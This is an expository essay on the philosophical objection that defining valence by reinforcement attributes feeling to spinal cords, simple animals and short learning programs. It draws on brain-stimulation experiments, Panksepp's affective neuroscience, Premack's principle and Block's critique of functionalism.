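# The liberalism objection to defining valence by reinforcement

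## Reinforcement, valence and feeling

Valence is the positive or negative character of a state. Pleasure and relief have positive valence, while fear and pain have negative valence. Other animals cannot describe such states in words, so researchers commonly judge an animal's states by what it will work to obtain or escape. The liberalism objection challenges the inference from this behavioural test to feeling, on the grounds that severed spinal cords, very simple animals and short computer programs also seem to pass the test, and few people think that any of these feel anything.

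In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that a rat will press a lever to send electric current into its own brain. Later mapping studies, reviewed in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, found that rats pressed especially vigorously when the current reached the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. Many people conclude that the rat feels something good. Teaching material from the Open University treats an animal's choice to switch the current on as evidence that the stimulated region is involved in a positive emotion. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp called the evidence from such rewards and punishments "close to definitive", though he conceded that most scientists who study emotion in animals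 remain agnostic.

The other finding comes from rats whose spinal cords experimenters had cut in the upper back, disconnecting the lower cord from the brain. When a leg muscle received a shock each time the leg was extended, the rats came to hold the leg up for longer and longer (Grau, Hudson and colleagues 2024, *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*). Few people conclude that the lower cord feels something bad. Yet in both cases a response has a consequence, and the consequence changes the response. Anyone who accepts feeling in the first case but denies it in the second has to identify a further difference between them and explain why it matters to feeling.

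### Learning from consequences and learning from cues

Reinforcement is a change in how often or how strongly an animal makes a response, caused by what follows the response. Many psychologists use the word only for increases and call decreases "punishment". In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) defines a reinforcer more broadly, as any stimulus that changes the probability of a response when the stimulus's arrival, end or omission depends on that response. The broader definition suits this dispute, which is as much about distress as about pleasure.

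Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and a punisher as anything it will escape or avoid. A dog that gets scraps when it sits by the table sits there more often, so the scraps are a reward. A child who burns a finger on a stove touches the stove less and may also learn to reach for an oven glove, so one punisher can weaken one response and strengthen another. These definitions refer only to behaviour, so the scraps count as a reward whatever the dog feels when it eats them. An experimenter can therefore apply the same definitions to a rat, a worm or a piece of tissue, which is convenient in the laboratory but also gives rise to the objection.

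In Pavlovian conditioning, one of several kinds of learning that psychologists distinguish, the learner comes to treat one stimulus as a sign of another, and nothing the learner does affects whether the second stimulus arrives. For example, a person's mouth waters at the ping of a microwave because food has often followed it.

In instrumental learning, the consequence of a response changes that response, which may be just a modified reflex. A walker who keeps catching a foot on a raised doorstep begins to lift the foot higher, usually without deciding to. The walker could already step, and catching the foot changed the height of the step.

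Operant learning is a more demanding kind of instrumental learning, in which the learner acquires an arbitrary response that is not part of its unlearned reaction to the stimulus. For example, a dog can learn to ring a bell on the back door to be let out, which dogs do not do by nature. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of the evidence on pain in fish, add that two signs of operant learning are that one reward can train many different responses and that many different rewards can train one response.

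Many authors treat "instrumental" and "operant" as synonyms. Grau and colleagues do so in one passage of their review, although Mason and Lavery take the distinction between the terms from earlier work by Grau's group. Grau and colleagues also doubt that the boundary is sharp. Closer study has shown that even lever-pressing for food, which looks arbitrary for a rat, builds on tendencies the rat already has. On Grau and colleagues' account, such tendencies heavily constrain learning in the spinal cord and have much less effect on learning that depends on the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, but this need not be a difference in kind.

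A response learned through reinforcement can stop depending on the value of its outcome. Experimenters test for this by letting an animal eat its fill of the food it has been working for and then giving it the chance to work again. Early in training the animal stops, because it no longer wants the food. After long training it may carry on, which psychologists call a habit. A person who flicks the switch each time they enter a room where the bulb died last week does the same. Rolls defines emotion in terms of reinforcers, but only while the goal still controls the action. On his view, neither habits nor Pavlovian responses such as salivation need an emotional state between stimulus and response. So even a theory that ties emotion closely to reinforcement leaves out some reinforced behaviour.

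### The purpose of a yoked control

A shock can alter an animal's behaviour without teaching it anything. It may excite the nerves, tire a muscle or leave a limb more sensitive, and any of these might look like learning. Experimenters therefore pair each trained animal with a yoked control, which receives the same shocks at the same moments regardless of what it does. In the spinal experiments, the position of the trained rat's leg determined when both rats were shocked. Both flexed the leg when the shock came, but only the trained rats held it up for progressively longer. Since both had received the same shocks, the relation between response and shock probably caused the difference.

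The yoked design has a known weakness. A trained animal's sensitivity determines how many shocks it and its yoked partner get, while the partner's sensitivity has no effect on the number. If animals differ in how strongly they react, the averages of the two groups can differ even though no animal has learned anything. Grau and colleagues therefore count an effect as learning only if it outlasts the training and appears when trained and yoked animals face the same test. A result that meets these conditions is good evidence that a consequence changed a response. It doesn't show whether the consequence felt like anything, because an unfelt consequence with the same effect on the response would produce the same difference between the groups.

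### Valence, felt valence and nociception

The word "reward" covers several things. The review *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* adopts a distinction between the experience of pleasure or disgust, the learning that a reward brings about, and the motivation to pursue it. Food normally produces all three together, so they are easy to confuse.

The term "valence" is similarly ambiguous. Some writers call a state positive if it leads the organism to approach and to repeat what it did, whether or not the organism experiences anything. Others hold that a state nobody feels cannot be good or bad for anyone. Felt valence is valence that is consciously experienced as pleasant or unpleasant. Writers disagree about whether any other kind exists, so the two terms should not be treated as equivalent without an argument.

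Ordinary descriptions tend to connect reinforcement with feeling without argument. RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, the Japanese research institute's account of experiments on mice, reports that the cord can link "an unpleasant feeling" with the position of a leg. The researchers had measured where the leg was and when the electric current flowed, and anything more in the phrase is interpretation.

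Evidence from people suggests that reinforcement can occur without felt pleasure. Mason and Lavery cite a study in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling no effect. This evidence is limited because the participants already knew how to press for the drug, so the study is more about how a response is maintained than how it is acquired. They might also have felt a very faint pleasure that they did not report.

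Nociception is the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened harm, whereas pain is an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain's definition, revised in 2020, describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies tissue damage or resembles one that does. Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. *Pain Perception and Modulation* notes that people with phantom limb pain hurt in an arm or leg that no longer exists to send signals. Conversely, researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia, and *The Consciousness of Pain* therefore cautions that measuring nerve activity supports only an inference to pain.

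Nociception also differs from reinforcement. A leg that jerks away from a pin shows nociception even if the jerk is the same on every trial, whereas reinforcement requires later responses to change. The spinal rats showed both. The lever-pressing rat was reinforced by a harmless stimulus, so its case does not involve nociception.

### Phenomenal consciousness

The word "felt" in "felt valence" refers to phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a headache. A person who smells smoke experiences the smell as well as responding to it, whereas a smoke alarm presumably only responds. Following Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats, philosophers often say that there is something it is like to be in a conscious state.

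Mason and Lavery separate phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which they define as consciousness that can influence action and, in people, speech. Researchers learn about phenomenal consciousness through access consciousness, chiefly by asking people what they experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex steer around obstacles that they say they cannot see. This condition, called blindsight, is one of the main reasons for thinking that quite capable behaviour can occur without the matching experience. Theorists disagree about whether experience can occur without any access. If it can, there may be experiences that no report or behaviour would reveal.

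"Sentience" causes confusion for a similar reason. Some authors use it for phenomenal consciousness of every kind, while others, including Mason and Lavery, use it only for the capacity for feelings with valence, such as pain and pleasure. A person can have some kinds of experience without others. Someone born unable to feel pain, for example, can still see, hear and enjoy things. Proof that an animal sees consciously would therefore not settle whether it feels pain or pleasure, and the liberalism objection is about feelings of that kind.

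### The vertebrate nervous system

The spinal cord runs from the base of the skull down the back. Sensory nerves enter it on the back side, and motor nerves leave on the belly side. Its outer white matter consists of long fibres, many of which connect the cord with the brain. The inner grey matter consists mostly of neurons with short local connections, which Grau and colleagues suggest help the cord combine signals. Circuits in the lower back can generate the rhythm of stepping without the brain. After a complete cut at chest level, a person feels nothing below the waist, yet the legs may still withdraw from a noxious stimulus. The person's report of feeling nothing is one reason so few people credit the lower cord with feeling. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the report comes from the brain, which has lost contact with the lower cord.

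The brainstem sits above the spinal cord and controls breathing and heartbeat. The cerebellum, which is important for coordinated movement, is attached behind it. The top part of the brainstem, the midbrain, contains many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in reward learning.

The forebrain lies above and in front of the midbrain. The hypothalamus, at the base of the forebrain, regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. The psychologist Eliot Stellar proposed that it contained separate centres for hunger, satiety, sex and sleep. Later experiments did not support this, but *The role of the lateral hypothalamus and orexin in ingestive behavior* finds considerable evidence that areas of the hypothalamus promote the pursuit of rewards in general. The thalamus, above the hypothalamus, passes signals to and from the cortex. The basal ganglia,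 deep in the forebrain, help select actions and support habits.

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the forebrain. Rolls holds that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, computes reward value and is at least on the route to felt emotion. Panksepp argues that raw emotional feeling originates in subcortical regions, meaning those below the cortex. As evidence, he notes that even play survives when experimenters remove the neocortex, the six-layered part that makes up most of the cortex in mammals, early in an animal's life.

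Much of the evidence comes from animals that have lost some of these parts:

| Condition | What still works together | What is missing or cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal (the cord below a complete cut) | Lower cord and the nerves of the hind limbs | The whole brain |
| Decerebrate | Spinal cord, brainstem, cerebellum | The whole forebrain, including the hypothalamus, thalamus and cortex |
| Decorticate | Spinal cord, brainstem, cerebellum, hypothalamus, thalamus | The cerebral cortex |

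Mason and Lavery report that scientists generally regard decerebrate mammals as free of pain and do not require anaesthesia for further surgery on them, but do require it for decorticate mammals. They add that not everyone accepts this view of decerebrate animals. A decerebrate rat has also lost its hypothalamus, which includes the region that an intact rat will work to have stimulated.

### The objection in brief

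If valence is defined by reinforcement, anything that changes its behaviour because of reward or punishment has valence, however simple it is and whatever it is made of. If some of these things feel nothing, then felt valence does not consist in reinforcement, and a rat's lever-pressing alone does not show that it feels something good. The objection gets its name because philosophers call a definition too liberal when it attributes a mental state to things that lack it.

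The argument draws on four groups of test cases: isolated spinal cords; simple invertebrates such as nematode worms and sea slugs; plants and single cells; and learning programs that adjust their choices in response to a numerical reward. Programs are included partly because of research on brains. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, and *The role of dopamine in risk taking* points out that machine learning uses similar signals.

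## The case for inferring feeling from reinforcement

The inference from reinforcement to feeling goes back to the Law of Effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed to explain how animals learn. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike supposed that when satisfaction closely follows one of an animal's responses to a situation, the connection between that response and the situation grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond that way when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

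Thorndike, like Rolls, defined his terms only by behaviour, although this wording of the law seems to explain learning by feeling. He called a state satisfying if the animal makes no effort to avoid it and often acts to reach or keep it, and annoying if the animal commonly avoids and abandons it. By this definition, a cat that keeps returning to a warm windowsill is in a satisfying state there.

The definitions also keep the law from being trivially true, as it would be if "satisfying" only meant "strengthening the response before it". An observer can notice that the cat seeks out the windowsill and then predict that it will learn something new, such as pushing a door, to get there.

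Thorndike thought that only observation could reveal which states satisfy an animal. Usefulness is a poor guide, since overeating and drunkenness satisfy many people and harm them. He guessed that satisfaction depends on what favours the life of the nerve cells at that moment, and he called an animal's learning "an instinct of its neurones". He also extended his law of effect to animals without distinct nerve cells, so it covered very simple creatures from the start. In such an animal, he wrote, the satisfying states would be those that its connecting system maintained, whatever that system was.

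### Rewarding and punishing the brain directly

Food acts on an animal through its tongue, stomach and blood, which makes it hard to tell where the reward takes effect. In the 1950s, experimenters avoided this problem by sending electric current directly to a chosen spot in the brain.

James Olds and Peter Milner, working at McGill University, first meant to explore a midbrain system that controls sleep, Olds recalled in a 1956 article reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*. They also wanted to know whether animals would seek stimulation at some sites. One rat kept returning to the place where it had received current. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that X-rays suggested the rat's electrode ended in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, but nobody verified the position definitively.

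Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats control the current themselves. According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account by the Stanford science-writing group NeuWrite West, each lever press sent a pulse to the rat's brain during the first three hours and did nothing during the next thirty minutes. The experimenters divided the time into thirty-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's revision notes report that, of fifteen rats, the four with electrodes in the septal area responded for 75 to 92 per cent of the time while the current was available, and for 6 to 21 per cent once it was not. At some other sites rats avoided the stimulation, and at many it made no difference.

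Olds and Milner called the effective sites "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself in these places". This is a behavioural definition, much like Thorndike's. NeuWrite West describes their reasoning in terms of a "rewarding sensation", which adds the claim that the rat felt something.

The current might have excited the rats or locked them into a compulsive movement, so the drop in pressing when it stopped does not by itself show that they were seeking it. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports further tests that bear on this. A rat that received no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current at a rewarding site, a rat pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. With current at a punishing site, it pressed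 two or three times in the whole experiment. At the best sites, rats learned to press within a minute or two and reached 5,000 or even 7,000 presses an hour. This may be partly because the reward reached the brain at once, since Thorndike had argued that a delay between response and satisfaction slows learning.

To test the idea of a compulsion, Olds had hungry rats run through a maze to reach a pedal that delivered the current. On the first day, their first run took over 100 seconds on average. It took about 50 seconds on the second day, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. The rats made each of these runs before receiving any current that day, so leftover excitement cannot explain the improvement, and they had learned where the current was and went to get it.

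Another apparatus measured how much pain the rats would endure for stimulation. After three stimulations at one lever, a rat had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another lever, and the shock to its feet increased as the test went on. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation endured far more pain than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without it. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Stimulation did not sustain pressing like this at every site. A rat with an electrode in the septal area might press 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had 24 hours.

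Olds's rats worked to add stimulation, although many psychologists at the time held that a reward only eases a need such as hunger, so that only discomfort drives behaviour. Of 76 electrodes placed more or less at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 produced approach and 11 produced avoidance. Olds took the separate approach and avoidance sites as a physical basis for the older view that both the pursuit of pleasure and the avoidance of pain drive behaviour.

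The evidence on punishment came from Delgado, Roberts and Miller (1954), who implanted permanent electrodes in the brains of seven experimental and four control cats at Yale. Physiologists had long known that current at certain points makes an animal look frightened or enraged, but the display might have been a set of reflexes that the current triggered. The Yale group therefore asked whether the disturbance could motivate the cats to learn, reasoning that if it could, it must involve more than motor reflexes. The cats did learn habits that ended the current or prevented it. Roberts later found places in the hypothalamus where cats learned which way to turn in a maze to escape the current, but he suggested that the current might be rewarding when it began. If he was right, stimulating a site need not be simply pleasant or unpleasant.

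These experiments show that the animals could learn new behaviour to get the current or avoid it. They don't show whether the animals felt it. Researchers also disagree about whether a rat that stimulates itself enjoys the current or only wants more of it.

### Panksepp's argument

Panksepp, who coined the term "affective neuroscience" for the study of the brain mechanisms of feeling, combined these results with two other kinds of evidence, emotional behaviour and human testimony. His argument runs as follows:

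1. Current at certain subcortical sites makes animals behave emotionally.
2. Animals will work to turn that same current on or off, and they return to or avoid the places where they received it.
3. People who receive current at comparable sites report emotional feelings.
4. The circuits involved are homologous in all mammals, which means that mammals inherited them from a common ancestor.
5. Other mammals therefore probably have feelings when these circuits are active.

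Panksepp presents this as a judgement about the weight of evidence, since he thinks experiments never prove anything outright. He also thinks scientists have worried too much about crediting animals with feelings they lack, and so have risked missing feelings the animals have.

*Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications* distinguishes seven kinds of emotional behaviour that electrical stimulation of the brain can evoke. It classes SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY as rewarding, and RAGE, FEAR and PANIC as punishing. Panksepp capitalises the names to show that he means particular circuits and not the everyday emotions. The behaviour is not enough to establish feeling, because some signs of emotion, such as the eager sniffing that goes with SEEKING, persist in fully anaesthetised animals, as Panksepp notes. The argument therefore also needs evidence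 that the evoked state matters to the animal.

Some of that evidence comes from the calls of rats. Rats make long calls at about 22 kilohertz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at about 50 kilohertz in pleasant ones. Panksepp reports that wherever electrical current in a rat's brain produced the chirps, the rat would also press a lever to receive that current. The chirps and the lever pressing therefore identified the same sites, though the two measures could have disagreed.

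Evidence from humans connects these measures with feeling. Panksepp writes that stimulating the periaqueductal grey, a region in the midbrain, gives people intense feelings that fade soon after the current stops, and that their reports generally match the behaviour the same stimulation evokes in animals. He relies on older clinical work, and the main text of his 2011 article gives no count of patients, sites or reports, so a reader cannot tell how often the match failed. Eliot Stellar independently reached a similar view. In a 1979 lecture, published as *Brain Mechanisms and Hedonic Processes* (1980), he examined the thesis that the same brain mechanisms serve motivated behaviour in animals and the pleasures people report, and suggested that reward and the reinforcement of learning also depend on them.

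### Triangulation

Panksepp (2003), in *At the interface of the affective, behavioral, and cognitive neurosciences*, calls his method triangulation. Researchers compare sensitive measures of behaviour, the brain mechanisms behind that behaviour in animals, and the experiences of people in related states. For example, many drugs reduce eating in both animals and people, but only a few do it by imitating the good feeling of having eaten enough. Others make the animal feel ill. Researchers can't tell the two kinds apart by measuring only how much a rat eats. It would help to test whether the rat likes or dislikes the drug's effects, find out which brain circuits the drug acts on, and ask people who take it how they feel.

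Panksepp concedes that without its human part, the method "could easily be dismissed as meaningless". In 2011 he repeated that research on behaviour alone cannot reach definitive conclusions, because it has no direct access to the brain mechanisms that underlie feeling. So by his own standards, learning from rewards and punishments does not show that something feels.

Panksepp names Marian Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour, as a critic of this method. She holds that nobody can test whether other species have conscious experiences the way one can test theories about hormones or brain activity. He answers that physicists also study things they cannot observe directly, by making predictions from a theory and checking them. His own theory predicts that if a drug or an electrode acts on a rewarding circuit in rats, people given the same treatment should report feeling better. According to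 *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on self-stimulation, Panksepp and pioneers of electrical brain treatment for depression have proposed a link between the circuits that rats press levers to stimulate and the relief of depression in patients.

A successful prediction of this sort shows that a circuit functions similarly in rats and people, but not quite that the rat feels anything. The circuit could function this way without producing any feeling in the rat, even if it contributes to experience in people. Panksepp (2003) comes close to admitting this when he says that the strategy should succeed even if animals have only "a smidgen" of the neural machinery that experience requires.

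His case against unfelt reward in animals therefore rests on further arguments, one of which concerns where feeling arises. Many theorists suppose that subcortical circuits only supply signals, which the cortex turns into feelings. Panksepp objects that this adds an unnecessary step. He also argues that subcortical sites need the least current to produce reward, and that no consistent body of evidence shows strong reward from stimulating the neocortex. Rats whose neocortex was removed at birth still stimulate themselves. Similarly, in Olds's experiments, rates of pressing tended to fall as the electrode moved towards the cortex. But Olds thought that the rate probably depended on how many reward cells surrounded the electrode's tip, and the easiest place to trigger a feeling need not be the place where it arises.

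Panksepp also argues that because rewards and punishments routinely come with feelings in people, anyone who thinks they work without feeling in other mammals should explain how. In 2011 he asked critics to show that human rewards and punishments are typically unconscious, and rightly said that no such body of evidence existed. In *Subcortical Sources* he asks only for evidence that they can work effectively in people without any change in feeling. The former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for morphine they said they could not feel come much closer to meeting this second demand than the first.

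### From a law of effect to a law of affect

Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, and later behaviourists went further, denying that emotions explain behaviour at all. Panksepp instead explains learning by feeling. For him, "reinforcement" properly names a procedure for training animals, and psychologists have never demonstrated a brain process that corresponds to the word. He thinks they have demonstrated circuits whose activity feels good or bad, and that this activity causes learning. He suggests in *Subcortical Sources* that learning may follow "Laws of Affect". On this view, an animal repeats a response because the response led to a good feeling.

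The liberalism objection applies to Panksepp only if he defines feeling by reinforcement, and his explicit statements favour the reading that he treats reinforcement as a sign of feeling. "By definition, emotional affects are subjectively experienced," he writes in 2011, so for him experience is what makes something an affect. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, a reply to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, he calls an animal's preference for places where it received stimulation one of the "premier secondary-process indices of affective states". An index can mislead in some cases and still be useful, as a thermometer reads high in a cup of hot tea but still helps doctors detect fever.

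Panksepp also ties reinforcement more tightly to feeling, saying that "reinforcement" is just our word for how the brain's "affective feeling networks" bring about lasting changes in behaviour. If that held for every case of reinforcement, anything that learned from consequences would have feelings, and the isolated spinal cord, if it feels nothing, would be a counterexample. He could avoid this by limiting the claim to intact mammals, but the cord would still show that consequences can change a response without feeling. That would weaken his challenge to his critics, because there would be at least one known way for a punisher to work unfelt. It would not show that rewards work this way in a whole rat, and it would not affect the evidence from human reports and shared circuits.

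### Crayfish and the reply from homology

The obvious answer to the liberalism objection for Panksepp's defenders is to restrict the kind of reinforcement that counts as evidence of feeling. On this view, when a rat presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation, its behavior is evidence of feeling because the current acts on circuits that rats share with people, and people report feelings when those circuits are active. A severed spinal cord is cut off from those circuits, and nematodes and computer programs never had them, so their learning from consequences is not evidence that they feel.

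This reply explains why human testimony is relevant to rats, and it was part of Panksepp's method from early on. But common ancestry is not enough, since structures with a shared origin can come to do different jobs. Panksepp accepts that the circuits are similar but not identical across species, so he needs the similarity to extend to whatever produces the feeling. The evidence for that has to come from the matching behaviour, chemistry and human reports.

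The reply is much less informative about animals with a different body plan. Panksepp's 2011 article claims feelings for all mammals and extends the picture to "probably all other vertebrates". *Drug-sensitive reward in crayfish*, which he wrote with Robert Huber and others that same year, reviews work showing that crayfish come to prefer places where they have received drugs that people abuse, such as cocaine and morphine. Panksepp uses the same test as an index of feeling in rats, and the paper's subtitle presents the crayfish as a model for studying SEEKING. Yet a crayfish has no hypothalamus or medial forebrain bundle. Its nervous system is a chain of ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, running the length of its body.

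The crayfish results suggest that some of the chemistry of reward is very old or evolved more than once. They supply the behavioural evidence for the triangulation, and the shared response to drugs supplies some of the evidence about the brain. Human reports are missing, because people have no similar ganglia that researchers could stimulate while asking what they feel.

A defender of the homology reply could say that the method doesn't settle whether crayfish have feelings. This is consistent, but it leaves the question open for most animals. The defender could instead say that crayfish feel nothing, but that would go beyond the evidence, since the mammalian circuits may be only one way of having feelings, and it would invite the charge of chauvinism. A third option is to count circuits that work in a similar way, whatever their ancestry. The defender would then have to specify how similar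 they must be, and in what respect, and a loose enough standard would again attribute feelings to the simplest learners.

Panksepp's evidence cannot settle that standard. He says that researchers know approximately where in the brain feelings arise but not exactly how. If researchers knew which property of the mammalian circuits makes their activity felt, they could look for that property in a crayfish's ganglia.

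## The objection that the definition admits too much

The liberalism objection comes down to a conflict between three claims:

1. Whatever reinforces a system feels good or bad to that system.
2. Consequences can reinforce the responses of isolated spinal cords, very simple animals and short learning programs.
3. These cords, animals and programs feel nothing.

Each claim is plausible. Rewards and punishments usually do feel good or bad to people, experimenters have reported learning from consequences in very simple systems, and few people worry about hurting a ten-line program. But the claims cannot all be true. If a shock reinforces a response in a severed spinal cord, and whatever reinforces a system feels good or bad to it, then the cord feels something.

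The objection needs only one sound case, so someone who showed that plants never learn and that the experiments on spinal cords were flawed would still have to answer the case of computer programs. A few lines of code can make a computer choose between two options, receive a number after each choice, and choose more often the option that has brought higher numbers. By Rolls's definition of a reinforcer, the number seems to reinforce the choice.

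The conflict also depends on the first claim having no exceptions, so it doesn't arise for someone who treats reinforcement only as a sign of feeling.

Every answer to the objection therefore gives up or amends at least one of the three claims:

| Answer | What it changes |
|---|---|
| All simple learners feel | Drops the claim that cords, worms and programs feel nothing |
| The simple cases don't really learn from consequences | Drops the claim that consequences reinforce them, one case at a time |
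| Feeling requires a richer kind of learning | Only learning of that kind involves good or bad feeling |
| Feeling requires integration or global broadcast | Reinforcers feel good or bad only in systems that combine their signals or share them widely |
| Feeling requires the circuits that mammals share (Panksepp's homology reply) | Reinforcers feel good or bad only when they act on those circuits |
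| Reinforcement is evidence of feeling | Whatever reinforces a system probably feels good or bad, with exceptions |
| Valence can be unfelt (the two-part strategy) | Whatever reinforces a system has valence for it, but need not feel like anything |

Most of these answers revise the claim that whatever reinforces a system feels good or bad to it. The objection would not apply to that claim if feeling were part of what "reinforcement" means.

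### Reinforcement without pleasure

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), the psychologist Paul Meehl explained how to define reinforcement without mentioning feeling. He was answering Leo Postman, who had warned that even with Thorndike's behavioural definitions, the Law of Effect risked becoming circular and so trivially true.

Psychologists could escape the circle by defining reinforcers as things that give pleasure or satisfaction. Meehl quickly rejected this option because pleasure would not help identify what reinforces motives that are unconscious or that people cannot put into words, and no one could use it to establish what reinforces a lower organism.

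He instead imagined a clever Martian who has hardly any needs or satisfactions and who watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it almost always turns right. The Martian notes everything that follows a right turn but not a left one. The rat twists its body to the right, ends up nearer a green wall, enters a wooden box with knots in the wood, gets closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds sunflower seeds. The Martian then varies these one at a time. Only the seeds affect which way the rat turns, and their effect is strongest when the rat has gone a long time without food.

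The Martian then discovers that seeds also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling. Meehl called such a reinforcer "trans-situational", meaning that it strengthens any response the animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His Strong Law is that, in addition, learning strengthens a response only through such reinforcers. Experiments could prove either law false, so neither is true by definition. A psychologist who has found that seeds reinforce rats' responses can then explain a new case of learning by pointing to the seeds, much as someone can explain why a door keeps closing by pointing to the spring on its far side.

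The Martian can find reinforcers without any notion of pleasure, so the claim that reinforcers always feel good is a further claim that needs its own evidence. It might still be true. The Martian could also learn which substances dissolve in water without knowing anything about molecules, even though those substances are made of molecules.

The Weak Law also suggests a stricter standard, that a reinforcer must be trans-situational. A shock that could train a spinal cord to raise a leg, but could train no other response the cord was able to learn, would not meet it. That might exclude some spinal learning, but it would not exclude a program whose reward can strengthen any of a hundred different choices.

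### Reinforcers that change places

Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, argued that no list of reinforcers exists, because whether an activity reinforces depends on which other activity it follows. He proposed that one activity will reinforce another if and only if the animal does the first at a higher rate when free to do either. If reinforcers all gave the same kind of pleasure, one might expect psychologists to be able to list them.

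Premack first tested the idea on a single capuchin monkey. Given one device at a time, the monkey pressed a lever about 50 times in a session and opened a hinged door about 100 times. He then locked the door so that only a lever press would release it, and the monkey pressed the lever about 120 times. When he reversed the arrangement, so that opening the door released the lever, the monkey opened the door no more than before.

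His larger experiment used a class of 33 first-grade children, who could play pinball or eat chocolates from a dispenser. In the first session, 61 per cent played more often than they ate. A few days later, some of these children had to eat a chocolate before each turn at pinball. They ate on average 25.5 more chocolates than in the first session, although one child who ate 81 more raised the average. Children with the same preference who could play freely ate only 5 more. So pinball reinforced eating for children who preferred pinball, and chocolate reinforced pinball in the ordinary way for those who preferred eating. Some children needed a hint from the experimenter to get started.

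These were different children, but the roles can also reverse within one animal. Eisenberger et al. (1967) describe a later experiment in which Premack made the same rats more likely to run in a wheel than to drink at one time, and more likely to drink than to run at another. Each time, the more likely activity reinforced the other.

Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, argue that Premack had found a special case of something more general. On their account, an arrangement reinforces an activity when it would otherwise keep the animal from doing as much of something else as it normally does. Let I be the amount of the required activity that earns an amount C of the other, and let i and c be how much of each the animal does when both are free. The required activity should increase when

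I/C > i/c

and decrease when I/C is less than i/c. Suppose that a child normally spends 20 minutes colouring and 5 minutes on arithmetic, so that i/c is 4. A teacher now allows one minute of arithmetic for every ten minutes of colouring. If the child colours for the usual 20 minutes, it gets only 2 minutes of arithmetic, so it should colour more. This seems backwards, since children usually prefer colouring, but Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan cite a study of schoolchildren that found just this effect. They also report that access to the same drinking can reinforce a rat's wheel-running, punish it or leave it unchanged.

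These findings make it hard to believe that reinforcers share one fixed hedonic property, since arithmetic can reinforce colouring under one rule but not under another. Pleasure could still be the cause. A child who plays more pinball may enjoy it more than chocolate, and arithmetic may become more appealing to a child who is allowed less of it than they would choose. But anyone who explains reinforcement by pleasure has to say how pleasant each activity is at each moment, and usually the only evidence is the behaviour that the pleasure was meant to explain. The findings also apply more to rewards than to pain. Premack left aversive events for separate treatment, and the spinal rats learned from shocks.

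### Block's dilemma

The claim that reinforcers feel good or bad could still be true as a theory of what feelings are. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, which includes what causes the state and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. The theory that a good feeling is whatever makes an animal repeat its last response is a very simple relative of this view. Functionalism appeals to many philosophers because it allows creatures with very different brains to share a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the rival theory that each type of mental state is a type of neural state seems to rule this out.

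In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block argued that no version of functionalism avoids both liberalism and chauvinism. He illustrated liberalism with a tiny theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes a person say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. A functionalist who defines pain by this theory replaces the words "pain" and "worry" with "some state", leaving only a pattern of causes and effects. It would be easy to build a machine that fits this pattern but has no pain, using artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states.

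Adding detail to the definition may not stop it from admitting too much. Block imagined a human body with a crowd of tiny people in its head. Each follows one simple rule, and together they make the body respond exactly as a particular person would. He doubted that the whole system would feel anything, even though it has the same pattern of states as the person.

A functionalist could exclude such systems by defining the role by the scientific psychology of human beings. Block thought that this led to chauvinism. He imagined Martians who trade with us, read our novels and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. A theory based on human psychology would imply that they do not really think or enjoy anything.

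The same choice arises over how to describe a system's inputs and outputs. If the theory requires movements of arms and legs, it excludes snake-like creatures that may have minds, and if it requires nerve impulses, it excludes anything without nerves. If it allows inputs and outputs of any kind, a rich enough person could manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits had the same structure as a human mind. Block thought it obvious that the economy would still have no mental states.

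The same choice arises in defining valence, as the crayfish example showed for Panksepp's homology reply. If valence is any state that makes a system repeat or avoid what it just did, a severed spinal cord may have it. If valence is activity in the reward circuits of mammals, a severed cord doesn't have it, but neither does an octopus, whose large brain evolved separately from ours, or any other mind built differently.

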